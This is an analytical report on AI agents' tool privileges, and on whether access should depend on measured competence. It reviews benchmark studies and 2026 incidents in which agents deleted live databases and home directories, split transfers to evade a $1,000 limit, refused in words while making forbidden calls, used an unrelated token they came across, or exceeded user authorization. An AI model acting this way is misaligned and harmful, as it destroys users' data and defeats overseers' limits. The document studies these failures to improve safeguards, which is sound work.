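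| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

Labels alone reduced early use of powerful tools by as much as 19.3 percentage points, in Qwen3.5-397B. But most of that reduction was a delay, as the share of runs in which this model used a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

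Larger models generally responded better to the labels and the instruction. Labels removed about a quarter of early use in the two small Qwen models and between half and two thirds in four of the five hosted models. Claude had little early use to reduce. Together, the labels and the instruction lowered the rate of any use by 38 points in Qwen3.5-397B and 30 in Kimi, compared with 7 in Qwen3-8B. Size does not fully explain these differences, since Qwen3-30B improved by 20 points and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 by only 12.

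Labels can also make a weak model worse at its job. With labels, Llama completed 45.2% of scenarios, down from 82.0%, as it called more tools that did not exist. This drop partly explains its low figures with labels. Claude completed only 19.9% of scenarios without labels because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. The study counts this as a failure to complete the task, although many owners would prefer it to an unauthorized shortcut.

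The labels' content mattered, not just the extra text. When Parkinson and colleagues instead labelled the tools with irrelevant response times, early use did not fall significantly in any model, and in DeepSeek it rose by 12.1 points. In a smaller test on the two small Qwen models, labels still helped when 30% of the costs they listed were random. But a model that follows slightly wrong labels may also follow ones that an attacker has altered. Even under the best condition for each model, five of the eight completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without a high-privilege tool. Labels are easy to add, but removing the tool is the only one of these measures that guarantees the agent won't use it.

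### Safety training and tool choice

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to change which tool it picks for a harmless one, so a good refusal score is not a good reason to give a small model powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Ministral-8B's harm score on a separate safety test fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much safer on that test, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

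Training models to choose tools carefully worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful tool use, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them for using a powerful one too early. This lowered Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. The training scenarios differed from the test scenarios, but in both, an ordinary tool failed once and then worked. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that a second attempt always succeeds, which is not true of real outages.

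### Do tools make models break rules?

The agents discussed so far were allowed to use every tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether tools also lead models to break an explicit rule. A simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received the same requests with and without a transfer tool, for a total of 1,500 runs. Some requests added a complication, such as a calculation or an emergency.

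| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B broke the rule (%) | Mistral 7B broke the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63 | 0 |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85 | 76 |
| Calculation needed first | 82 | 57 |
| Claim of special authority | 44 | 26 |
| Emergency | 12 | 18 |

These figures are for runs with tools and include attempts that the bank blocked. The larger model broke the rule more often on four of the five types of request. In one example, the user asked to transfer 2,000 dollars. Without a tool, the model replied that the amount was over the limit, but with a tool it made two transfers of 1,000 dollars each.

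Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations, but their comparison can't show this. Without a tool, a model can't make a forbidden transfer, so the rate of forbidden transfers in that condition is zero by design. The fairer comparison is with what the models wrote. Llama never proposed breaking the rule in text, which does suggest that it behaved differently with a tool. Mistral, however, gave rule-breaking answers to 18% of the emergency requests without tools, exactly the rate at which it broke the rule with them. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes both models as perfectly compliant in text.)

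The comparison between the two models does not have this flaw, because both had the same tools. But two models are too few to show that stronger models break more rules, and Mistral may have complied more often only because it attempted fewer transfers.

The paper also reports that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs that needed a calculation but completed one in only 41%, and cites this as evidence that safeguards hide bad behaviour. But the study's design implies that half of these runs took place in a bank that blocked such transfers. If so, Llama could have behaved the same way in both settings and produced the same figures.

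### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) avoids the problem of the impossible transfer by comparing what a model says with what it does in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models tools for sensitive records in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Most prompts used known tricks to make the model retrieve data it shouldn't. A model could make a forbidden tool call and still refuse in its final answer.

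All six models sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them. Instructions to check that each action was authorized made this rarer, but 219 cases remained across the six models, or about 5% of runs. In some of these cases, a model may have looked up the data first and then decided not to share it. That is less harmful than passing the data on, but if the tool were destructive, the call itself would do the damage and a later refusal would not prevent it.

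In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request in its reasoning as an attempt to get around its safety rules. It then decided to use the tools anyway and rely on their access controls to enforce what was allowed, and it asked for four sets of production credentials. Software outside the model blocked the calls. In general, blocking forbidden calls reduced the amount of private data that reached the user, but did not detectably reduce how often the models attempted them.

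Under a neutral prompt, Claude looked much safer than the other five models, avoiding all forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models differed little, each avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Some of Claude's advantage may still come from sound judgement about when not to use tools.

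Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison with and without tools in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They tested eleven image-processing models on harmful requests, such as a photograph of a person with a question about how to pick their pocket. A model failed if it gave a harmful answer, which it could do with or without tools. The tools only zoomed in, labelled objects, read text or ran code on the image.

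All eleven models gave harmful answers more often with tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points, which is far smaller than the jumps in the bank test. The increase did not depend in any simple way on how safe or strong the model was. The rate of harmful answers rose from 66.3% to 71.2% for AdaReasoner-7B, the smallest model, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

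Using the tools seems to matter more than what they return. The failure rate was 34.2% with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image and 34.0% with a real one. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer made refusals more common, which suggests that models partly lose track of the request as tool results accumulate. These tools could not change anything outside the conversation, so the experiment shows how often failures occur but not how severe they can be. But if an agent with more dangerous tools lost track of a request in the same way, it could take harmful actions as well as write a bad answer.

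### Going beyond the user's permission

Agents also exceed their authority when the request is harmless. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user allowed. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing private code, then reports the correct fix.

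The test environment was designed to allow such actions, so the agents always had more privilege than the user had granted. They exceeded what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

| Model | Completed the task (%) | Exceeded its authority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7 | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 | 19.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8 | 23.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but GLM exceeded its permissions 50% more often. Across all 24 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, task completion did not correlate with staying within permission. More reasoning didn't help overall either. The rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But all four models are fairly strong, so the study doesn't show how much more often a really weak model would overstep.

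Each task behind the 19.2% figure contains a temptation based on a known failure, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. But the study looked only for oversteps chosen in advance, so it may have missed others. *SNARE* (2026), which cites real cases of agents deleting records and wiping databases, reports a similar rate of 19.5% for coding agents on harmless tasks. Its scenarios were also designed to provoke overstepping, though, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

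Stating an agent's limits in the prompt can greatly reduce overstepping. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do. Removing that statement from the same tasks raised the rate to 17.1%. Users rarely write out such limits, so a test that includes them may make an agent look safer than it is in practice.

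Agents that asked the user a question before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Cautious agents may ask more, so this does not show that asking prevents overstepping. A question can also come too late to help. In 68% of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after it had first overstepped.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents take more care when overstepping would do direct harm, such as losing data or money. In 91 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the stakes were higher. Owners therefore can't count on an agent to be more careful with a more dangerous tool.

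## What do deployed agents and their accidents show?

Developers increasingly install tools that let agents change things, and in 2026 several agents with such tools destroyed data that their users needed. The best-documented cases mostly involved strong models, so using a strong model does not rule out a severe accident. The reports cannot show whether weaker models cause such accidents more often, because nobody has counted the runs that ended without one.

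### What developers install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found 73,338 candidate servers on the code-hosting site GitHub and the tool registry Smithery, and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, entries with no user stars and entries that were not really servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted their tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file, a mailbox or a bank account. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

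Action tools make up only 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, accounted for most of the rise. An agent may need such a tool for many tasks, but the tool gives it more privilege than almost any single task requires.

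Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as editing files. Payment tools are a growing exception. Stein counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

The download figures are only a rough guide to use. They cover just 3,854 of the servers, and they count installations rather than calls. Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a browser server with twenty action tools adds far more to the action share than a search server with one tool adds to the perception share. The figures also leave out private tools and many that run remotely, and they may reflect what developers try out more than what they use every day. The study is good evidence that agents in general can do more damage than before, but it doesn't record which model received which tools, so we can't use it to work out how much of that power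 weaker models hold.

### PocketOS and the token in another file

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls the most capable model in the industry at the time.

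The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It needed an access token, a string that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. A single call deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept with it in nine seconds.

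Crane hadn't given the agent a tool for deleting databases. But the agent could read files and run commands, and it came across a password that gave it the rest of the access it needed to delete one. An owner assessing an agent's privilege therefore needs to count every credential it can reach as well as its listed tools.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation fits the facts, but it is weak evidence of why the agent made the deletion call, because the model composed it afterward.

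Crane and Railway disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project, but concedes that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Both agree that the token involved had far more privilege than its purpose required.

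The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and the next morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, though some reports describe part of it as permanently lost.

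Railway also now delays deletions made by software for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions customers made through its website. An agent is just as likely to delete something by mistake as before, but the mistake now does much less damage. The protection has limits. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery, and Railway replied that the two situations were very different.

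### A live database in place of a disposable one

In late July, Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website. The most detailed account is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. The command accepts the address of a "shadow database", a disposable copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that did not include them.

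The agent noticed the damage, stopped and told the developer it was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. One wrong parameter caused the accident, and a benchmark would score that error the same as a wrong date in a calendar search.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the developer's complaint that "dumb models" such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 had never wiped the database. This is weak evidence that stronger models are more dangerous, because the earlier models may not have had the same direct access or ever had to change the database's structure. Also, if an accident happens once in a thousand sessions, most people will never see it with any model, weak or strong.

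Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on Prisma's own blog, that disasters of this kind are failures of tools, not of agents. That is partly convincing here. A safeguard in the command against emptying a database that held real data would have stopped any model from making this mistake. But the agent supplied the wrong address, and a more careful agent would have checked it first.

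### A home directory and a change of model

The August case is the most directly relevant to comparing weaker and stronger models, because the model changed partway through the session. Guillemot (2026), the developer who lost the files, described the accident in *Bad news*, a series of posts on 26 August.

Guillemot's agents kept filling /tmp, the folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of leftovers. Guillemot asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of the folder, which the system would later empty. Fable wrote a script to check which agents were still running, and Guillemot told it the script seemed over-complicated. Without being asked, Fable then started an adversarial review of its design, a search for ways it could fail. The review twice triggered a safety classifier, software that screens a session for signs of risk. The first time, the system switched the session from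 Fable to Claude Opus 5, and the second time to the older Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 correctly identified that the /tmp folder might contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another place on the disk, and that a careless deletion could follow the link and destroy the data there. The model wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside /tmp. To show that the script would refuse to delete anything else, the model ran it on the home directory, which holds a user's own files. The script deleted the home directory and left the files in /tmp in place.

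Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 GB, including a week's work. Many files could be recovered from GitHub, and OpenAI's Codex pieced others together from fragments left on the machine. The developer, Guillemot, had used the lost development environment for many years and planned to rebuild it.

Accounts of the final error differ. Guillemot writes that the script's protection failed when the model tested it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026) that the protection worked and the deletion came afterwards. The test had stored the location of the home directory in a variable, and when the model cleaned up after the test, it reused that variable and deleted what was there. Tom's Hardware also blames a mix-up of variables. In both versions, the model tested a deletion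 script on the folder it most needed to protect, when an empty dummy folder would have worked just as well.

### Did the switch cause the deletion?

The decisive error came from Opus 4.8, which wrote the script and ran the test after the safety system switched the session from Fable. Tom's Hardware reports that the switch may have contributed, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Nobody seems to have rerun the session with Fable to see whether it would have made the same mistake, and Fable had started the review that led to the test.

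Other models have made similar mistakes without any reported switch. In July, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model would try to set up a temporary directory by changing HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's location, and then delete the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and ran it without its usual protections.

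Claude Opus 5, the second model in Guillemot's session, also made such an error when it deleted a user's whole profile directory during a routine backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. According to the technology site KOCPC, the agent mistook the user's folder for a temporary one because it was working on Windows through software that writes folder paths in the style of another operating system.

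To measure the effect of the switch, someone would have to replay sessions like Guillemot's many times with each model. Let p_F be the share of replays in which Fable deletes the home directory, and p_O the share in which Opus 4.8 does. If p_O is larger, then the share of Opus 4.8's deletions that would not have happened under Fable is at least

**1 − p_F / p_O**

Suppose Opus 4.8 made the mistake in 2 out of 1,000 replays and Fable made it in 1. The switch would then have caused at least half of the deletions. If both models made it equally often, the replays would give no reason to blame the switch. Without these rates, we can't tell from a single accident whether the switch made the mistake more likely.

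The safety system replaced Fable with Opus 4.8 but did not reduce the access that Guillemot had granted while Fable was doing the work. Whatever the switch contributed to the damage, Opus 4.8 could still delete files in the home directory. Any rule linking access to competence would have to adjust access when the model changes.

### A season of television

In October, the producers of the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge* lost the finished season a few weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the edited episodes. The backup system had also failed, so months of editing were lost. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the season again from the beginning.

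TV4, the company that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both explanations can be true, since someone must have given the agent access to files with no working backup. Neither the model nor the agent's job on the server is known, so the case doesn't help compare weaker and stronger models. But it does show how much the state of the backups can matter, because PocketOS recovered its live database, while no one could restore the edit the television producers lost.

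These accidents look like mistakes, but strong models have also taken hostile action. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted.

### Why strong models fill the accident reports

It would be easy to conclude from these cases that strong models are the dangerous ones. But the number of reported accidents depends on much more than how often a model makes mistakes:

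**reported accidents = runs with destructive access × accident rate × share reported**

Accident totals can mislead when one model has had far more chances to cause harm than another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a strong model has 200,000 runs in which it could delete something important, and does so by mistake once in every 20,000. That makes ten accidents, and if half of them become public, five are reported. A weaker model makes the mistake once in every 5,000 runs, but its owners trust it with such access in only 10,000 runs, so it causes two accidents. Even if both became public, the strong model would appear in more than twice as many reports, although its error rate is a quarter of the weaker model's.

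The real figures are unknown, but the first factor probably favours strong models in this way. People tend to give the most access to the models they trust to work alone. PocketOS was using what its founder considered the best model available, and the developer in the July case let Opus 5 work directly on a live database. Popularity also matters. Claude Code had contributed to 69% of the servers in Stein's data that showed signs of AI help in their first month. Even if Claude models had fewer accidents per run than their competitors, they could easily appear in more accident reports.

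Whether an accident becomes public depends partly on how dramatic it is and who it happens to. Crane's post described an agent that "confessed", and the first post in Guillemot's thread received more than 50,000 views. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread, concerns a Railway customer who lost a storage volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that a deletion through the company's software interface was immediate and permanent. Nothing indicates that an agent was involved, but the case shows that the same kind of loss can attract little attention. It also suggests that publicity may influence whether a victim gets help, which makes published accidents a poor guide to how often data can be recovered.

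Smaller failures are even less likely to become public. If a weak agent calls the wrong search tool or stops halfway through a task, its owner may not notice, and has little reason to write about it if they do. An agent that changes the wrong record could do serious damage without anyone tracing it back to the agent.

Collecting more cases doesn't solve these problems. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Halamish and Tokarev assembled 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 on behalf of Cyera, a data security vendor. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They identified 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

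The list is useful for finding cases to investigate, but it can't provide an accident rate because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Its totals are also hard to interpret, since the three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some cases, such as robotaxis that stopped in the road and stranded their passengers, have little to do with agents that call tools. The article also describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Railway had restored the data a month before the article appeared.

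Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More agents would produce more accidents even if each agent became safer, and growing press interest would mean more of those accidents were reported. The researchers also think that many incidents never become public, because companies keep them quiet or fail to notice them.

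The experiments that gave every model the same tools are still better evidence than any list of accidents for comparing weaker and stronger models. They found that small models chose needlessly powerful tools most often. Calculating an accident rate for real use would require records of uneventful runs as well as accidents, including the model and its access for each run. The companies that run the agents are the most likely to have these records.

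## Should access to tools depend on measured competence?

A competence gate gives an agent a tool only after the agent passes a specified test. It makes most sense when a task needs a tool that could do lasting harm and the owner wants the agent to use it unsupervised. There is little point in gating a search tool, and even a strong model may not be reliable enough to pass the gate for the most destructive tools.

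### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct call to a tool is worth B, a wrong call costs H, and the agent's calls are correct with probability q. If the agent uses the tool unsupervised, the average value of a call is

**qB − (1 − q)H**

Unsupervised use pays only if this is above zero, which means

**q > H / (B + H)**

The table shows this threshold for four levels of harm, along with the average value of a call for two agents.

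| Cost of a wrong call (H) | Break-even competence | Agent right 90% of the time | Agent right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × B | 50% | gains 0.80B | gains 0.98B |
| 9 × B | 90% | breaks even | gains 0.90B |
| 99 × B | 99% | loses 9B | breaks even |
| 999 × B | 99.9% | loses 99B | loses 9B |

The competence threshold for access is low for most tools that only read. If a useless search does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, a search tool is a net benefit as long as more than about 9% of the agent's searches are useful. Tools that read private data are an exception.

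Any model needs far more competence to take irreversible actions. In the invented email example, the user lost 300 minutes when the agent deleted the wrong message. If a correct deletion saves 20 seconds, the harm from an error (H) is 900 times the benefit of a success (B), and the agent must be right about 99.9% of the time to break even. Even the best model in GuardianAgentBench, where tools sometimes malfunctioned, fell far short of that.

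When a task doesn't need a tool, B is zero and the threshold is 100%. If the tool can do any harm, no level of competence justifies leaving it in the tool set.

The rule assumes that withholding the tool costs nothing, which is often false. Let A be the value of what happens instead, such as a person doing the job by hand. The threshold becomes

**q > (H + A) / (B + H)**

Suppose an agent's failure at a job would do nine times as much harm as its success would do good. If nothing would be gained or lost by not using the agent, giving it the tools for the job is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If a person would otherwise do the job for half the net benefit of the agent's success, the threshold rises to 95%. If leaving the job undone would cause a loss twice as large as that benefit, as it might during a server outage, the threshold falls to 70%.

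The rule also assumes that q is the agent's success rate on the kind of request in question, and that H is the average harm from its wrong calls. One rare disaster can account for most of that average. The rule also treats a single call as the whole task. If a task takes ten calls and any of them could spoil it, the agent needs to get about 99.9% of calls right to complete 99% of tasks correctly. Finally, the owner has to count harm to other people, such as the customers who came to collect their cars when PocketOS lost its database and who had had no say in what the agent could access.

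### How undo functions and approval change the threshold

An undo function lowers the average loss from a wrong call. If the owner notices and reverses a share u of wrong calls, with a loss of U on each, the average falls from H to uU + (1 − u)H. In the email example, a bin that lets the user restore any message in two minutes reduces the average loss from 900 to 6 times B, and the threshold from 99.9% to 86%.

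Human approval also prevents some of the harm, but every review takes time. Suppose a reviewer rejects a share d of wrong calls, accepts all the correct ones, and spends c on each review. The tool is then worth having if

**q > [(1 − d)H + c] / [B + (1 − d)H]**

The next table applies these formulas to a tool with H at 99B. It assumes that each review costs 5% of B.

| Safeguard | Competence needed |
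|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| Reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong calls | 98.9% |
| Automated check that catches 89% | 92.0% |
| Reviewer who catches 90% | 91.3% |
| Undo that works for 95% of errors and costs B each time | 85.5% |

Review can make a large difference or almost none, depending on how careful the reviewer is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding job. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. Testers also became less careful with practice, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

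The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Obvious dangers may also be easier for an automated check to catch than a plausible command with one wrong value. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is strong evidence that approval becomes routine. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, because careful users would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all were safe.

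Asking users for approval less often may help. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people look closely when the question is important enough, although plans also give them more to disagree with. Constant prompts can also lead people to switch the checks off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts disabled. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

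In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends checking the reviewers as well as the agent. It advises organizations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, since very few rejections or very fast decisions may be signs of rubber-stamping. Planting wrong calls, as Anthropic did, would be a more direct test because it measures d.

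### The case for a competence gate

The break-even rule is the basic argument for making tool access depend on competence. Two agents can have the same tool, task and safeguards and differ only in q, the chance that a call is right. If a wrong call does 20 times as much harm as a right call does good (H = 20B), the threshold for q is 95.2%. An agent that is right 99% of the time then gains an average of 0.79B per call, while one that is right 90% of the time loses 1.1B. Giving both agents the same access means either forgoing the first agent's gain or accepting the second's loss.

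Models' results on ToolPrivBench differed enough for it to matter whether access to tools depends on measured competence. Tests would also be a fairer basis for access than model size, which predicts performance poorly.

Claude Code already has a similar gate. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is available only with certain newer models. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms, these are Sonnet 5 and later, Opus 4.7 and later, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models. A session with any other model starts in Manual mode, where the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so access doesn't depend on size alone. But the gate is based on model names rather than test scores, and may reflect technical compatibility as well as competence.

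This gate also controls supervision rather than tools, because an older model can still run the same commands if the user approves them. Supervision and tool access both matter, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) explains that they are separate choices. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. Its five levels range from the user directing all the work to the user only being able to watch the agent and shut it off. An agent could run unattended all day with only a calculator, or have many powerful tools and stop for advice at every step.

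Feng and colleagues argue that developers should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and not let it rise automatically with capability. A strong agent can consult its user before every action, and a weaker one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues (2023) expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as AI systems grow more capable. These views are compatible because it can be unwise to leave an agent unsupervised even when it is capable of working alone.

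An agent that fails a competence test could still keep the tool but have to ask for approval before each use, provided that the reviewer catches enough errors.

### Gating by consequence

The simplest alternative to a competence gate is to sort actions by the harm they could do, regardless of the model. Singapore's framework mostly takes this approach. IMDA asks organizations to consider whether an agent can change data or only read it, whether they can reverse its changes, and how sensitive its data is. To estimate the likelihood of an error, they should consider the agent's autonomy, the difficulty of the task, and the complexity of the system. The list doesn't include the model's measured competence, but IMDA doesn't present it as complete and separately recommends testing, before deployment, whether agents call the right tools correctly.

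Dayos, one of the framework's case studies, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the accounts structure, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

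This method doesn't require testing the model, and it still works if the model is worse than expected. But the owner has to judge H correctly. Dayos, for example, treats access requests and password resets as fully reversible. It can withdraw access its agent granted by mistake, but it can't take back confidential data that someone has already copied.

Dayos also takes competence into account, but indirectly. It rules out the top tier because of "the current maturity of agentic AI" and plans to reconsider as safeguards improve. This applies one judgement about q to all agents instead of assessing each model separately. A single judgement works well when H is very small or very large, because nearly every model falls on the same side of the threshold. When H is in between, it restricts stronger models unnecessarily or trusts weaker ones too much.

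### Least privilege for each task

OWASP, a non-profit organization that publishes security guidance, also recommends limits that don't depend on the model's competence. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets an AI system do damage when its output goes wrong, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause might be a poor model or an attacker planting instructions in an email. OWASP traces the weakness to tools with too many functions, permissions that are too broad, or too little supervision. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

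In OWASP's main example, an assistant that summarizes email only needs to read messages, but its developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send them. An attacker's email could then trick the model into forwarding private messages. A read-only tool or a mail account that grants the assistant read-only access would prevent this. Requiring the user to press "send" would also help, though the evidence on routine approval makes this the weakest of the three. OWASP also advises developers to enforce permissions in the mail system or database rather than let the model decide what is allowed.

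Least privilege lowers H without requiring anyone to know q, and it removes tools for which B is zero. An owner should therefore apply it before considering a competence gate. It can't settle every case, because some tasks need a dangerous tool. For example, an agent asked to delete a thread needs permission to delete.

Permissions are also hard to fit to each task because, as IMDA notes, most current systems set them in advance, while an agent's needs can change from one task to the next. A mail assistant that sometimes deletes messages may therefore have the delete permission all day. The owner can require approval before each deletion, provide an undo function, or require the agent to pass a test.

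### Using the rules together

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil in which an agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it can have. The owner then chooses a level at or below that limit, depending on the risk, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them.

One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues judge it capable of working towards a goal without step-by-step supervision, but a person still approves its important actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another agent helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is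 down a well.

The framework's capability levels describe what kind of work an agent can do, such as planning or coordinating tools, but not how often it does that work correctly. An agent that plans well 60% of the time could have the same level as one that plans well 99% of the time. A competence gate based on the break-even rule would also need the agent's error rate.

### Objections to a gate

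Competence varies between tasks, as it did for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so passing one test may be weak evidence of passing another. A gate therefore has to cover a particular tool and kind of request. Even then, an average can mislead. Suppose an agent is right on 99.9% of clear requests and 82% of ambiguous ones, and one request in twenty is ambiguous. Its overall score is 99%, but with H at 9B, it should act on the clear requests and ask about the ambiguous ones. That works only if the agent or its scaffold can tell them apart, which the gate would also have to test.

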